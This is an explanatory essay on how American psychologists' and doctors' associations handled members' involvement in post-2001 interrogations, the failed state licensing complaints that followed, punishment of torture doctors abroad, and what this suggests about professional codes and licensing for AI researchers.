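In 2005 the American Psychological Association told its members that they could ethically help the government question suspected terrorists, partly because a psychologist could keep the questioning safe. The AMA rejects much the same harm-reduction argument for doctors taking part in executions. A year later, the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association told doctors not to take part in interrogations. Psychiatrists are doctors and most psychologists are not, but the military used both for the same work. The psychologists' association did not ban the work outright until 2015, after an investigation found that its officials had secretly shaped its ethics policy to suit the Defense Department.

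### What the consultation teams did

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States held suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba, and at secret CIA prisons. President George W. Bush let the CIA use "enhanced interrogation techniques", such as sleep deprivation, painful stress positions and waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over the face of a strapped-down prisoner. The psychologists' association later hired lawyers to investigate its conduct. Their report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), describes how health professionals became involved.

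In August 2002, the Justice Department advised that physical pain was torture only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. It also advised that interrogators were not committing torture if they honestly believed they would not cause such pain, and that they could show this belief by consulting experts. A psychologist's advice could therefore help protect an interrogator from prosecution.

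That summer Major General Michael Dunlavey, a commander at Guantanamo, asked for mental health staff to help his interrogators. The navy's criminal investigators already had a team of behavioural scientists who advised them behind the scenes. Dunlavey borrowed that team's name, "behavioral science consultation team", but wanted his own team in the interrogation room. Its first members were the psychologist John Leso, the psychiatrist Paul Burney and a technician. They arrived in July expecting to treat soldiers for combat stress, and neither Leso nor Burney was trained in interrogation.

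In September the team attended a course at Fort Bragg, an army base, that drew on military training in which volunteer soldiers undergo mock abuse to learn how to resist it if captured. Soon afterwards, Leso and Burney's superiors told them to draft an interrogation policy. Their memo listed three levels of pressure. The mildest included telling a prisoner that he would stay at Guantanamo forever unless he cooperated. The next included stress positions, 20-hour interrogations and a month of isolation, and the harshest included cold water and convincing the prisoner that he might be about to die. Leso and Burney also warned that these methods could cause harm months or years later and would probably produce inaccurate information.

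Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the first two levels and one method from the third in December 2002. By then, interrogators had begun using the new methods on Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom the government accused of being an intended September 11 hijacker. Leso, a psychologist, was helping to apply the methods within weeks of warning about them in writing. According to the interrogation log, he recommended a swivel chair to keep al-Qahtani awake. Rumsfeld suspended his approval in January 2003 because the navy's top lawyer, Alberto Mora, threatened to sign a memo calling most of the methods cruel or torture. In April he approved a revised list.

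The CIA had no consultation teams, but it hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, as interrogators. It waterboarded one prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, at least 183 times, and had Mitchell and Jessen interrogate him and also assess his psychological stability. A psychologist in the agency's medical office objected to this double role. When others in the CIA called Mitchell's work unethical, Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist who worked for the agency, wrote an opinion that the association's ethics code should be read "flexibly", and Mitchell continued. Mitchell later told Hoffman and colleagues that a professional association's views would not have changed the CIA's operations. If so, a ban could have affected only the military.

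### The 2005 task force

In November 2004 the *New York Times* reported a Red Cross allegation that psychologists at Guantanamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The psychologists' association responded by setting up a task force on ethics and national security, usually known as PENS. The association's staff first suggested a fairly balanced membership. The board asked for nominations instead and received 111, about 70 percent of them psychologists outside the military and government. A committee of three elected leaders and the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, then chose ten people. Six worked for the military or the Defense Department, three did not, and the tenth was a nonvoting chair.

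The task force's most influential member was Morgan Banks, the senior psychologist in the army's special operations command. Banks had helped to organise the Fort Bragg course, and had praised Leso and Burney's memo while advising against physical pressure. Another member, Larry James, had replaced Leso at Guantanamo. A task force on interrogation needs some people who know the work, but they made up two-thirds of this one and were judging whether their own work was ethical.

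The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) sets out the task force's reasoning in twelve statements. The members, who met for three days in June 2005, held that the ethics code still applies when a psychologist is not treating anyone. They reasoned that psychologists also have duties to society, including protecting innocent people from attack, and that psychologists have long advised the police. They added that stress and unclear rules can lead people to behave badly, and that psychologists know how to notice and correct this.

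The psychologists' rules did set some limits. Psychologists could not take part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and had to report it. They also could not treat a prisoner while advising his interrogators, or use his medical records to harm him, though they could read those records.

But the task force did not define torture or rule out any particular technique, even though the Justice Department's narrow definition of torture was already public. Michael Wessells, a professor at Columbia University, wanted to use the definitions in the Geneva Conventions. Members from the Defense Department replied that they could not publicly oppose their government. An early draft would have forbidden psychologists to advise on techniques that cause psychological distress, except for a clear and legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Banks replaced even this loose ban with a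 reminder that the prisoner might be innocent or know nothing useful. Another statement let psychologists obey the law when they could not reconcile it with the ethics code.

Wessells accepted the report because Behnke promised a casebook within four to six months that would list which techniques were wrong. Less than a week after the meeting, the association's board declared an emergency and adopted the report as policy by email. Six months later nobody had started the casebook, and Wessells resigned.

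### How the doctors decided

The psychiatrists were also divided. In October 2005 their board wanted to keep them out of all interrogations, but in November their assembly, which represents members from different regions and groups, voted to ban only "coercive" ones. A joint committee worked out a compromise close to the board's version, and 66.4 percent of the assembly supported it in May 2006, according to Psychiatric News' *Assembly, Board Pass Statement On Detainee Interrogations* (2006). The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Psychiatric Participation in Interrogation of Detainees* (2006) forbids psychiatrists to be in the interrogation room, suggest questions or recommend techniques for a particular prisoner, but it allows them to teach interrogators about mental illness and the effects of particular techniques.

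Thomas Grieger, who represented military psychiatrists, objected that the rule would also prevent harmless advice, such as to ask more open-ended questions or spend time building rapport. Paul Appelbaum, who led the joint committee, replied that even a lawful interrogation is coercive and deceptive, because nobody would need to interrogate a prisoner who wanted to talk. His argument is a good reason to keep psychiatrists out of gentle interrogations as well as brutal ones, but it also counts somewhat against training interrogators, which the association allows.

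The AMA adopted its own rule the next month. *Physician Participation in Interrogation* (2022) includes its ethics council's report on whether doctors should monitor interrogations to protect prisoners. The council thought that a proper interrogation would not need a medical monitor, that doctors often can't predict whether a technique will cause harm, and that interrogators might rely on the doctor to stop them. Like the psychologists' task force, the council believed that professional ethics still apply to someone who is not treating the prisoner. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether an expert's presence would protect the prisoner.

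The Defense Department responded to the doctors' refusal by relying on psychologists. Under its June 2006 instruction, doctors would not ordinarily join the consultation teams but could if no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the official responsible for military health, said that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the policy. Marks and Bloche (2008) pointed out in *The Ethics of Interrogation* that the military did not give up psychiatrists entirely. The doctors' bans therefore seem to have shifted the work of advising interrogators to psychologists more than they reduced it.

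### The members' referendum

In 2007 the psychologists' governing council strengthened its stance against torture but rejected an amendment that, wherever human rights lacked protection, would have limited psychologists to treating prisoners, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychologists Adopt Resolution Updating Position on Torture*. Opponents of that decision collected more than 1,000 signatures to force a postal vote of the members. They won it in September 2008 by 8,792 to 6,157 on a record turnout, according to the Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Coalition Statement on APA Referendum* (2008).

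The new policy barred psychologists from working at detention sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. Democracy Now! (2008) reported that the association's president, Alan Kazdin, wrote to President Bush about it.

Most of the members who voted in the referendum disagreed with their leaders, but the vote changed little at the Defense Department. In 2013 the department's policy on psychologists in interrogations still included the full task force report. Behnke had been teaching ethics on the army's training course for the consultation teams since 2006, and was still doing so when Hoffman and colleagues investigated. He had never told the board that the lectures were part of interrogation training.

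### The Hoffman report

In a book published in October 2014, the journalist James Risen accused the association of working with the government to permit abusive interrogations. The association hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, to find out whether its officials had colluded with the government "to support torture". Over nearly eight months, his team of six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They could not force anyone to talk and had no access to classified information, but the association gave them its files, including thousands of old emails.

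These emails are the strongest evidence in the report. Before the task force met, Behnke wrote nearly all the messages that its chair sent to the members. Banks proposed that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", and the task force adopted the phrase. It came from a draft army policy that he had written with Debra Dunivin, the psychologist then supporting interrogations at Guantanamo. For at least three years afterwards, Behnke regularly cleared the association's public statements with Banks, and told him that "discretion about prior review is essential".

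Dunivin had sent Behnke a list of suggested members, including five of the six military and Defense Department psychologists the committee chose. She was married to Russ Newman, a senior official at the association, who attended the meeting and argued for the outcome the Defense Department wanted. Nobody disclosed this conflict of interest.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's rules no stricter than the department wanted. The officials mainly wanted to please the department, but they also wanted good publicity and more work for psychologists. They had strong reasons to suspect that abuse was continuing and deliberately avoided finding out. The investigators did not find that officials knew this for certain, that they intended to support torture, or that the CIA had influenced the task force's conclusions.

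### The 2015 ban and its effects

On 7 August 2015, a month after the report came out, the association's council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. Under the resolution, as quoted in APA Division 28's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015), psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" such an interrogation. James cast the only vote against, according to KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015).

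According to Just Security's *The APA's Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists' Complicity in Torture*, the ban also keeps psychologists from working at Guantanamo unless they work for the prisoners or an independent human rights body, or treat military personnel. This is stricter than the doctors' rules, which let military doctors treat prisoners there. But unlike the AMA's rule, the ban does not cover ordinary police interrogations in the United States.

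The ban had a quick effect. At the end of 2015 the *New York Times* reported that General John Kelly, whose command oversaw Guantanamo, had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with prisoners because of the new rule. The military complied with a private association that had no power over it, unlike prisons that need a doctor for an execution. Complying was probably much easier than it would have been in 2002, because the prisoners had been in custody for years and had little new intelligence to give.

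The withdrawal also deprived prisoners of some psychological care. In August 2018 the council blocked a proposal to let military psychologists treat them again, according to the British Psychological Society (2018). Supporters had a reasonable case, since therapy is not interrogation. But prisoners had good reason to distrust any psychologist in uniform, which would make therapy difficult. No later decision to loosen the ban is widely known, and it appears to still be in force in 2026.

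### The military psychologists' defence

Banks and other military psychologists argue that their presence made interrogations safer. They say people with complete power over others tend to use it more and more harshly unless someone stops them, and a psychologist can recognise this "behavioral drift" early. James, who took over from Leso in 2003, told the investigators that both of them kept trying to persuade commanders that building rapport worked better than abuse.

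This may well be true, but the accounts come mostly from the psychologists themselves and their colleagues. The log of al-Qahtani's interrogation also shows that a psychologist who favoured gentler methods could still assist with harsh ones. James's explanation was that Leso was young and inexperienced and had no legal authority to stop the interrogation. That makes Leso less blameworthy, but it also suggests he was poorly placed to protect the prisoner.

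Hoffman and colleagues point out that the task force gave psychologists the conflicting jobs of restraining the interrogator and helping the interrogation succeed, while everyone around them was under pressure to prevent another attack. If safety had been the only aim, the task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring.

A task force of the Society for Military Psychology also questioned the accuracy and completeness of the *Hoffman Independent Review*, which had cost almost $5 million. Hoffman made some corrections after the report's release. The critics mainly object that the military had already tightened its rules by 2005, so an association that matched those rules was not permitting abuse. This objection has some force and could explain why officials believed the assurances they received. However, Banks would not list sleep deprivation or stress positions as forbidden in 2005,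 and still would not when the investigators interviewed him ten years later. He told them that holding a prisoner in a push-up position might be acceptable.

Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman were among those who sued Hoffman, his firm and the association for defamation in 2017. A judge in Washington dismissed the case in 2020. Much of the argument on appeal was about a local law that protects public debate from lawsuits, not whether the report was accurate.

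### Does dependence on an employer explain the difference?

The Defense Department is one of the largest employers of psychologists and gives them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. In the 1990s it also trained about ten psychologists, including Dunivin, to prescribe psychiatric drugs. The association wanted psychologists to be able to prescribe because this would help them compete with psychiatrists. In early 2005 the department was deciding how large a part psychologists would play in interrogations. Hoffman and colleagues found no grant or contract that had bought the association's support. The association's officials were protecting the whole profession's relationship with the department, and they could do so by writing rules the department liked. An association of AI researchers might face similar pressure, because a few companies employ most of the people who build the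 most capable models.

The record of the doctors' associations partly supports this explanation. Most doctors work outside the military, so the AMA had less to lose by displeasing the military. Military psychiatrists had their own branch within the psychiatrists' association and asked for looser wording, but they were a small minority and lost. But refusing also gave psychiatrists' rivals the leading role in a new field, and the assembly's vote of November 2005 shows that an association can favour a looser rule without depending on the Defense Department.

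Two former presidents of the psychiatrists' association, Sharfstein and Summergrad, attribute the difference to medical tradition instead. Sharfstein visited Guantanamo in October 2005 with the psychologists' president and senior military doctors. When the military doctors asked why psychiatrists objected to the work and psychologists did not, he cited the Hippocratic Oath. Tradition may have helped, but psychologists also had "do no harm" in their own code. The task force left that sentence out of its report and quoted the next one.

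How the associations made their decisions probably mattered too. The psychiatrists' board and assembly disagreed openly for seven months before settling on a rule. The psychologists' task force took three days and voted to keep its discussions private, and the board made the report official policy without first holding a vote of the full council. When members voted in 2008, 59 percent of those who voted chose the stricter rule. This suggests that the Defense Department's influence worked mainly through a few officials, and that a vote of the members in 2005 might have gone differently. The department was still a major employer of psychologists in 2015, but once the emails were public, only one council member voted for the position its officials had defended for ten years.

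## Who has lost a licence for helping to torture?

No American doctor or psychologist is known to have lost a licence for helping with the interrogations at Guantanamo or in the CIA's prisons. In other countries, courts and medical bodies have punished at least 85 doctors since 1975 for helping with torture or war crimes. They usually did so after the government responsible had fallen or had itself condemned what happened.

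Stephen Behnke, the American Psychological Association's ethics director, told Hoffman's investigators that protecting the public was the job of state licensing boards, not the association. Just Security's *Beyond the APA*, an article by a lawyer who advised many of the complainants, reports that boards in New York, Ohio, Texas, Louisiana and Alabama received complaints about military or CIA psychologists, but none brought charges. The safe-harbour laws that protect execution doctors don't cover interrogations, so these boards had fewer legal excuses for not acting.

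### New York and the missing patient

Steven Reisner, a New York psychologist, complained to the state in July 2010 about John Leso, who had helped to write Guantanamo's list of harsh methods in 2002. Reisner alleged that Leso had recommended increasingly abusive techniques and directly supervised their use on Mohammed al-Qahtani.

New York's Office of Professional Discipline refused after three weeks to investigate Leso. Its director, Louis Catone, wrote that Leso had not been practising psychology as state law defines it, because the prisoners were not his patients. Catone saw no basis for opening a case unless a court convicted Leso of a crime.

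New York's definition of psychology covers observing, evaluating and modifying behaviour for purposes that include eliminating "undesired behavior", making organisations more effective and improving mental health. The state argued that the law was meant to cover "therapeutic, healing type" work. Reisner replied in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Respondents' Cross-Motion to Dismiss* that the word "patient" does not appear in the definition. He added that the army had hired Leso as a psychologist, required him to keep his licence and given him access to prisoners because he was licensed.

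The state's reading has some basis, since most of the listed purposes describe helping somebody, and nobody at Guantanamo was trying to improve al-Qahtani's mental health. But a psychologist who assesses a defendant for a court isn't treating anyone either, and it would be strange if New York could not discipline one who abused the defendant. Even the psychologists' 2005 task force had not excused psychologists on the ground that they weren't treating anyone. Reisner's best point was that, under Catone's rule, a psychologist who harms a patient through carelessness can lose the licence, but the state cannot discipline one who sets out to harm a prisoner, because the intention to harm shows that there was no therapy.

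Reisner sued and lost in August 2011. Judge Saliann Scarpulla ruled in *In re the Complaint of Steven Reisner v. Louis Cantone* that he lacked standing. New York law lets "any person" complain, and under it the state "shall investigate each complaint which alleges conduct constituting professional misconduct". Scarpulla held that this did not entitle every complainant to an investigation, particularly when the office had decided that the complaint was not about psychology.

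Reisner therefore had to show an injury different from the public's. He said the state's inaction made his licence less valuable. Scarpulla found this too speculative, and added that licensing exists to protect patients, not the prestige of psychologists. New York courts occasionally let a citizen sue without such an injury over a matter of great public interest, and had allowed a suit against a village mayor who married same-sex couples without marriage licences. Scarpulla thought the exception too narrow to cover the Leso case, so no court decided whether Catone had read the definition correctly.

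### Larry James in Louisiana and Ohio

Larry James, the army psychologist who took over from Leso in 2003, held a Louisiana licence and later an Ohio one. In February 2008 Trudy Bond, an Ohio psychologist, complained to Louisiana's board that he was responsible for psychologists who had taken part in abuse. Bond, Reese and colleagues (2011), in *Memorandum Contra of Petitioners to Respondent's Motion to Dismiss*, say the board dismissed the complaint as filed too late. She had filed it less than five years after James's first posting at Guantanamo ended.

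Louisiana law allows anyone "aggrieved by an action of the board" to go to court. In Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Dr. Trudy Bond VS Louisiana State Board of Examiners of Psychologists* (2010), the judges reasoned that the board had taken no action, so no one could be aggrieved by one. They found no law that obliged the board to discipline anyone, and noted that Bond did not claim to have treated any of the prisoners. By this reasoning, a board is least open to court challenge when it does nothing. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (2021) cited the ruling when it turned away a complainant in an unrelated case.

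Ohio's board had also rejected a complaint from Bond in 2008, while James was applying for his licence there. In July 2010 she tried again with a veteran, a minister and a mental health advocate. Their 50-page complaint, filed with more than 1,000 pages of documents, accused James of breaking 18 provisions of Ohio's laws and rules, according to an account they wrote for Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. They alleged that his team had used psychological skills to find and exploit prisoners' weaknesses while interrogators threatened prisoners with rape and death, stripped them and shackled them in painful positions.

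Some of the evidence came from James's own memoir, *Fixing Hell*. According to the complaint, he at first only watched while an interrogator and three guards forced women's underwear on a nearly naked man, and stepped in when he feared someone would get hurt.

James said in his defence that the army had sent him to clean up abuse, and that every board to look at the allegations had found no probable cause. CBS News' *Ohio Board Won't Pursue Guantanamo Abuse Claim* reports his point that no prisoner, guard or psychologist had come forward to say "With my own eyes, I've seen Dr. James do X, Y or Z". Much of the complaint did rest on his rank and on when he was at the base, which is weaker evidence than eyewitness testimony. But no board had held a hearing, and most of the possible witnesses were prisoners at Guantanamo or soldiers.

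The complainants met Ohio's board in September 2010 to answer its questions, but the board had none. In January 2011 the board wrote that it was "unable to proceed to formal action in this matter", without giving a reason. The complainants sued, asking only for a proper investigation and a hearing, or at least an explanation. Ohio also lets citizens sue over matters of great public importance, but a magistrate decided, and a judge agreed, that this was not such a matter and that any injury to the public was "not serious".

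Bond and colleagues raised a practical problem that the court never dealt with. The military requires its psychologists to hold a state licence and relies on state boards to police them. If the boards consider military work outside their concern, nobody outside the military checks it.

### James Mitchell in Texas

The Texas complaint went furthest. James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who designed the CIA's methods, had never practised in Texas but had kept his licence there. In June 2010 a Texas psychologist, Jim Cox, accused him of misrepresenting his qualifications to the CIA, designing a "torture regime" with no scientific basis, and taking part in the torture. Mitchell called the complaint libellous and said he was not free to discuss any work he might have done for the agency.

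The board did not dismiss the complaint as legally insufficient, and it scheduled a hearing for February 2011, according to Texas Tribune's *Paging Dr. Mitchell* (2011). The American Psychological Association took the rare step of writing to the board. Mitchell was not a member, but the association said it would have expelled him if he were and if the accusations were true, the Texas Tribune reported. The statement required very little of the association, which could not expel him and had taken no action against members such as Leso.

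The hearing was closed and no complainant attended, according to Valtin (2011), an anti-torture blogger relaying an Associated Press report. The board dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Newspapers had already linked Mitchell to the waterboarding of Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA waterboarded 83 times. Mitchell has since described waterboarding prisoners in a memoir and in testimony at Guantanamo.

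The boards deserve some sympathy, because a small state psychology board with no access to classified files would have struggled to prove what happened in a secret prison in Thailand. That difficulty might excuse closing a case after a serious attempt to investigate, but New York refused to begin an investigation, and Ohio turned down the witnesses it was offered.

### Counting the punished

The fullest count of doctors punished in other countries comes from Steven Miles, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Minnesota who runs an online archive of cases. In *Medical Associations and Accountability for Physician Participation in Torture*, Miles (2015) counted 85 in 16 countries since 1975: one in 1975, 12 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s and 51 since 2000. Those figures add up to 84, so one case is missing from the breakdown.

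Miles's total includes any doctor whom a court or medical body punished for helping with torture or war crimes, even if the punishment was a prison sentence or expulsion from a voluntary association rather than the loss of a licence. Miles (2014) estimated that licensing boards held about two-thirds of the hearings and criminal courts the rest, but did not say how many hearings ended a career.

The rise since 2000 is probably real, though better searching may account for some of it. Miles knew of 36 punishments since 2000 when he wrote the earlier paper and 51 less than two years later. Some of the additional 15 may have been older cases he had only just found.

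Eighty-five punishments in forty years is about two a year worldwide. By 2015 Miles had also listed 89 countries where doctors were known to have helped with torture but none had been punished. *The Torture Doctors* (Miles, 2020) still listed no doctor from the United States among those held accountable.

### Greece and South America

The first modern case was in Greece, where a military junta ruled from 1967 to 1974. In 1975 a court martial tried soldiers who had tortured prisoners, along with Dimitrios Kofas, a military doctor. Prisoners called him the "orange juice doctor" because he prescribed orange juice for their injuries. The court sent him to prison, and he served at least part of the sentence, but by 2015 he was apparently practising medicine again.

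Argentina also relied on its courts. Its medical association took no action, according to Miles, but by 2015 judges had sent ten doctors to prison. The case of Jorge Bergés, a police doctor, shows how much punishment depended on politics. A court convicted him in 1986, three years after the dictatorship ended, but he went free the next year under a new law that excused subordinates who had followed orders. Congress annulled that law in 2003, and a court convicted Bergés again in 2004 for helping to take a baby from a woman who had given birth in custody.

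In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, medical associations and human rights groups led efforts to discipline doctors who had helped to torture. Brazil's regional medical councils could revoke a doctor's licence, the heaviest professional penalty. After military rule ended, Rio de Janeiro's council revoked the licence of Amílcar Lobo, an army doctor who had examined prisoners during their torture. Uruguay's doctors also pursued colleagues who had worked for the dictatorship that fell in 1985.

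Chile's medical association expelled six doctors for overseeing torture under General Augusto Pinochet, according to *Doctors must be held accountable for complying with torture* (Medical Xpress, 2008), a reposted press release. The release presents the expulsions as coming after the regime lost power, but Miles dates Chile's first punishments to the 1980s, and Pinochet ruled until 1990.

The Chilean association was taking a risk. In 1986 the government jailed its president, Juan Luis González, for helping to organise a national strike. The association also had little formal power. Pinochet had turned the professional associations into voluntary bodies in 1981, so a doctor expelled by the association could keep working, as could one expelled by the AMA. Losing its official role may even have helped the association to act, since it no longer exercised power on the government's behalf.

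Activists in South America have also used public shaming where courts and councils were slow. One group, whose name translates roughly as "If there is no justice, there will be denouncing", publishes files on doctors and officers and organises protests outside their homes and offices. Miles credits this movement with a major role in getting courts and medical boards to act, and formal penalties followed the shaming.

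### The doctors who failed Steve Biko

South Africa's best-known case also came while the government responsible was still in power. In September 1977, police in Port Elizabeth fatally injured the head of Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement against apartheid. Ivor Lang, a government doctor, examined Biko and certified that he had found nothing abnormal, despite Biko's visible injuries. Lang's superior, Benjamin Tucker, later saw that Biko was seriously ill but let the police drive him more than 1,000 kilometres to a prison hospital in Pretoria. Biko made the journey naked in the back of a Land Rover and died the next day.

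The South African Medical and Dental Council, which controlled doctors' licences, decided in 1980 that there was no case for a hearing against Lang and Tucker. Several doctors sued, and in 1985 a court ordered the council to hold one. The court accepted that the doctors who sued had a sufficient interest in whether the council upheld their profession's standards. Reisner and Bond lost with a similar argument in the United States. The council then found both men guilty of misconduct. It reprimanded Lang and eventually struck Tucker off the register, eight years after Biko's death. It restored Tucker's licence in 1991, after he apologised.

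South Africa's courts kept some independence under apartheid, and the medical council faced years of pressure from doctors at home and abroad, so pressure from colleagues may not be enough to get torture doctors punished under other governments. The council also punished Tucker and Lang for neglecting a dying man, which any medical council would recognise as misconduct, so it did not have to decide whether doctors should work with the security police at all.

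### The British doctor and Baha Mousa

Baha Mousa, a 26-year-old hotel receptionist, died in British army custody in Basra, Iraq, in September 2003. Soldiers had hooded and beaten him over about 36 hours, and he had 93 injuries. Derek Keilloh, the unit's medical officer, tried to resuscitate him and later said he had seen only dried blood around Mousa's nose.

In December 2012 a British medical tribunal decided that this was dishonest. It accepted that Keilloh had tried hard to save Mousa, but found that he must have seen the injuries and had failed to protect the other prisoners or alert senior officers. It struck him off the medical register nine years after the events on the military base, when he was working as a family doctor in Yorkshire. *Military Doctors and Deaths by Torture*, Miles's article on the case in Bioethics Today, contrasts it with "the polite silence of medical communities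 that let their torturers live among them".

The British state had clearly disowned what the soldiers did, even though the regime had not changed. It had banned hooding and stress positions in interrogations in 1972, after the scandal in Northern Ireland. A soldier had pleaded guilty to inhumane treatment, the Ministry of Defence had paid compensation, and a public inquiry had condemned the abuse in 2011. The tribunal could therefore punish the doctor without contradicting the government. According to Miles, British doctors who helped with abuse in Northern Ireland or the colonies went unpunished.

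### Why the state usually moves first

Licensing boards mostly punish torture after the state has stopped defending it, partly for practical reasons. While a regime lasts, it holds the records, and witnesses are in prison or afraid. Board members may also be afraid, or may owe their posts to the government. New York's office made its dependence on the state explicit when it said it would need a criminal conviction before it could investigate Leso.

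The American government only partly disowned the interrogations. President Barack Obama banned the CIA's techniques in January 2009, but the Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2012 without charging anyone. New York's condition was never met because no one was convicted.

A change of government doesn't by itself lead to doctors being punished. No Soviet psychiatrist was punished for locking up dissidents, and after reunification Germany ignored the doctors who had helped East Germany's secret police with torture. The countries that did punish doctors also had people who kept demanding it, and Miles thinks most of that pressure came from outside the medical profession.

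Some writers argue that medical bodies should not discipline doctors for helping to torture, because governments order torture and should answer for it. Miles replies that governments and their courts rarely want to punish doctors who served them. The record supports him, but it also shows that medical bodies have seldom been much more willing to punish these doctors.

Miles wants associations to declare that helping with torture is punishable with no time limit, so that a doctor cannot count on a regime staying in power until the deadline for complaints has passed. The WMA took a related step in 1997, after several African and Asian doctors accused of war crimes fled to Europe, by urging national associations to make sure that such doctors could not get a new licence until they had answered the allegations. It is uncertain whether either measure would deter anyone, because a prison doctor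 who refuses to help may lose a job or worse that same week, while one who agrees might not be punished for decades, if ever.

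## What does AI research lack that medicine has, and could a licence supply it?

The doctors who helped to torture prisoners had licences, so a board could have punished them. AI researchers don't need a licence, so anyone a company will hire can help build frontier AI, the most capable general models. The harshest penalty that computing's professional associations can impose on a member is expulsion. Several writers want governments to license AI engineers much as they license doctors. Licensing would let a board enforce a code of ethics, but a board set up by a government probably couldn't enforce the code against work the government wanted done.

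### What the computing associations can do

Two of the field's largest associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), have codes of ethics broad enough to cover dangerous AI. IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. ACM's 2018 revision of its code added guidance on technologies that even their developers find opaque and on releasing systems that modify themselves, according to the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM. But neither code names any kind of AI system that members must refuse to build.

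ACM enforces its code through an ethics committee. Under the procedure in force in 2022, anyone could complain about a member, usually within 180 days of the alleged breach, and the committee's chair could decline to pursue the complaint. If an inquiry found a breach and the member contested the penalty, ACM's governing council normally held a private hearing. The council could punish someone only if at least three-quarters of all its members agreed. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans from conferences and from ACM's publications in between.

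ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* records a March 2024 update to the enforcement policy, and ACM now sends appeals to a committee instead of its president. Expulsion still appears to be the heaviest penalty.

The bylaws of IEEE (2022) allow complaints within five years of the misconduct or its discovery. A hearing board considers the evidence, and two-thirds of that board and then two-thirds of the directors must agree that the member did wrong. The directors can reprimand, demote, suspend or expel the member. An expelled member can keep working, as can a doctor expelled by the AMA, but medicine also has board certification and licences, and most programmers have neither.

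*Communications of the ACM* reported in 2023 that ACM received only five to ten complaints a year under its code, of which two to five were fit to investigate. ACM received about 100 a year about plagiarism and other publishing misconduct. It chiefly wanted the 2018 code to become part of the industry's "ethical ambience", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting, didn't expect the code to work mainly through punishment.

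Private associations can discipline even prominent members and win in court. In 2024 IEEE removed Min Wu as president of its Signal Processing Society because it judged that she had made statements harmful to another member's reputation. It also barred her from leadership posts, with the ban eventually set to last until the end of 2027. A New York appeals court upheld the decision on 30 December 2025, treating the bylaws as a contract that members accept when they join (FindLaw, *In re Wu v. Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*). IEEE therefore has plenty of legal room to enforce its code.

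But Wu's case was a dispute inside the association. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* requires a clear connection between the conduct and IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, so IEEE might turn away a complaint about a model that a member built for an employer. ACM can also decline a complaint if another organisation has a bigger interest in the matter, as an employer usually would.

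IEEE's bylaws also let it help engineers who risk their livelihoods by following the code. It can publish findings in an engineer's favour or submit a brief in a court case. This resembles the World Medical Association's promise to support doctors who refuse to help with torture, although neither kind of support replaces a lost salary.

Neither computing association has much power over the people who build frontier AI. No law or leading AI company is known to require them to join, and nobody appears to have counted how many have. By 2024 ACM was exploring whether it could apply its code to non-members, but it seems able to penalise them only by barring them from its own conferences and journals. Separate organisations run the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

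### Medicine and AI development compared

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many of them resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt warned against giving this resemblance much weight. He argued that AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles work.

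Doctors share a broad aim, the health of the patient, and the law requires them to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient and works for a company that owes its main duty to its shareholders, who may want something different from the people its systems affect.

This is still true in 2026, but it may matter less for a ban on superintelligence than for the broad principles, such as fairness, that Mittelstadt discussed. The ban on helping with executions doesn't depend on the prisoner being a patient, and some of its defenders say he isn't one. AI researchers would still have to agree that building superintelligence betrays some purpose of their work, but many who build frontier models believe they are helping humanity.

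Mittelstadt's second difference is professional history. Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it has revised its rules after its worst failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and still have no such tradition. But medicine's record suggests that a new rule can come quickly, as the Declaration of Tokyo did after the scandal in Northern Ireland. A shared tradition made such rules easier to justify, but a recent embarrassment usually prompted them.

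Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees, accreditation and past case decisions. AI principles tend to rely on words like "fairness" and "dignity", which people can sincerely interpret in conflicting ways, and each developer chooses its own interpretation. This gap has probably narrowed the most since 2019, because the leading companies now test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. But each company still largely decides for itself which results would make it stop.

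The fourth difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence, and Mittelstadt found nothing equivalent for AI developers. He cites an experiment in which ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a review of research on many professions, which found that a code reduces unethical behaviour only if organisations build it into their culture and enforce it. Hardly any of the American doctors surveyed knew of the AMA's policy on executions, which fits these findings.

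This difference still holds for individuals. Governments have begun to regulate AI companies, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties mainly on the organisations that supply or use AI systems. An engineer who helps one company break the rules can usually take a job at another.

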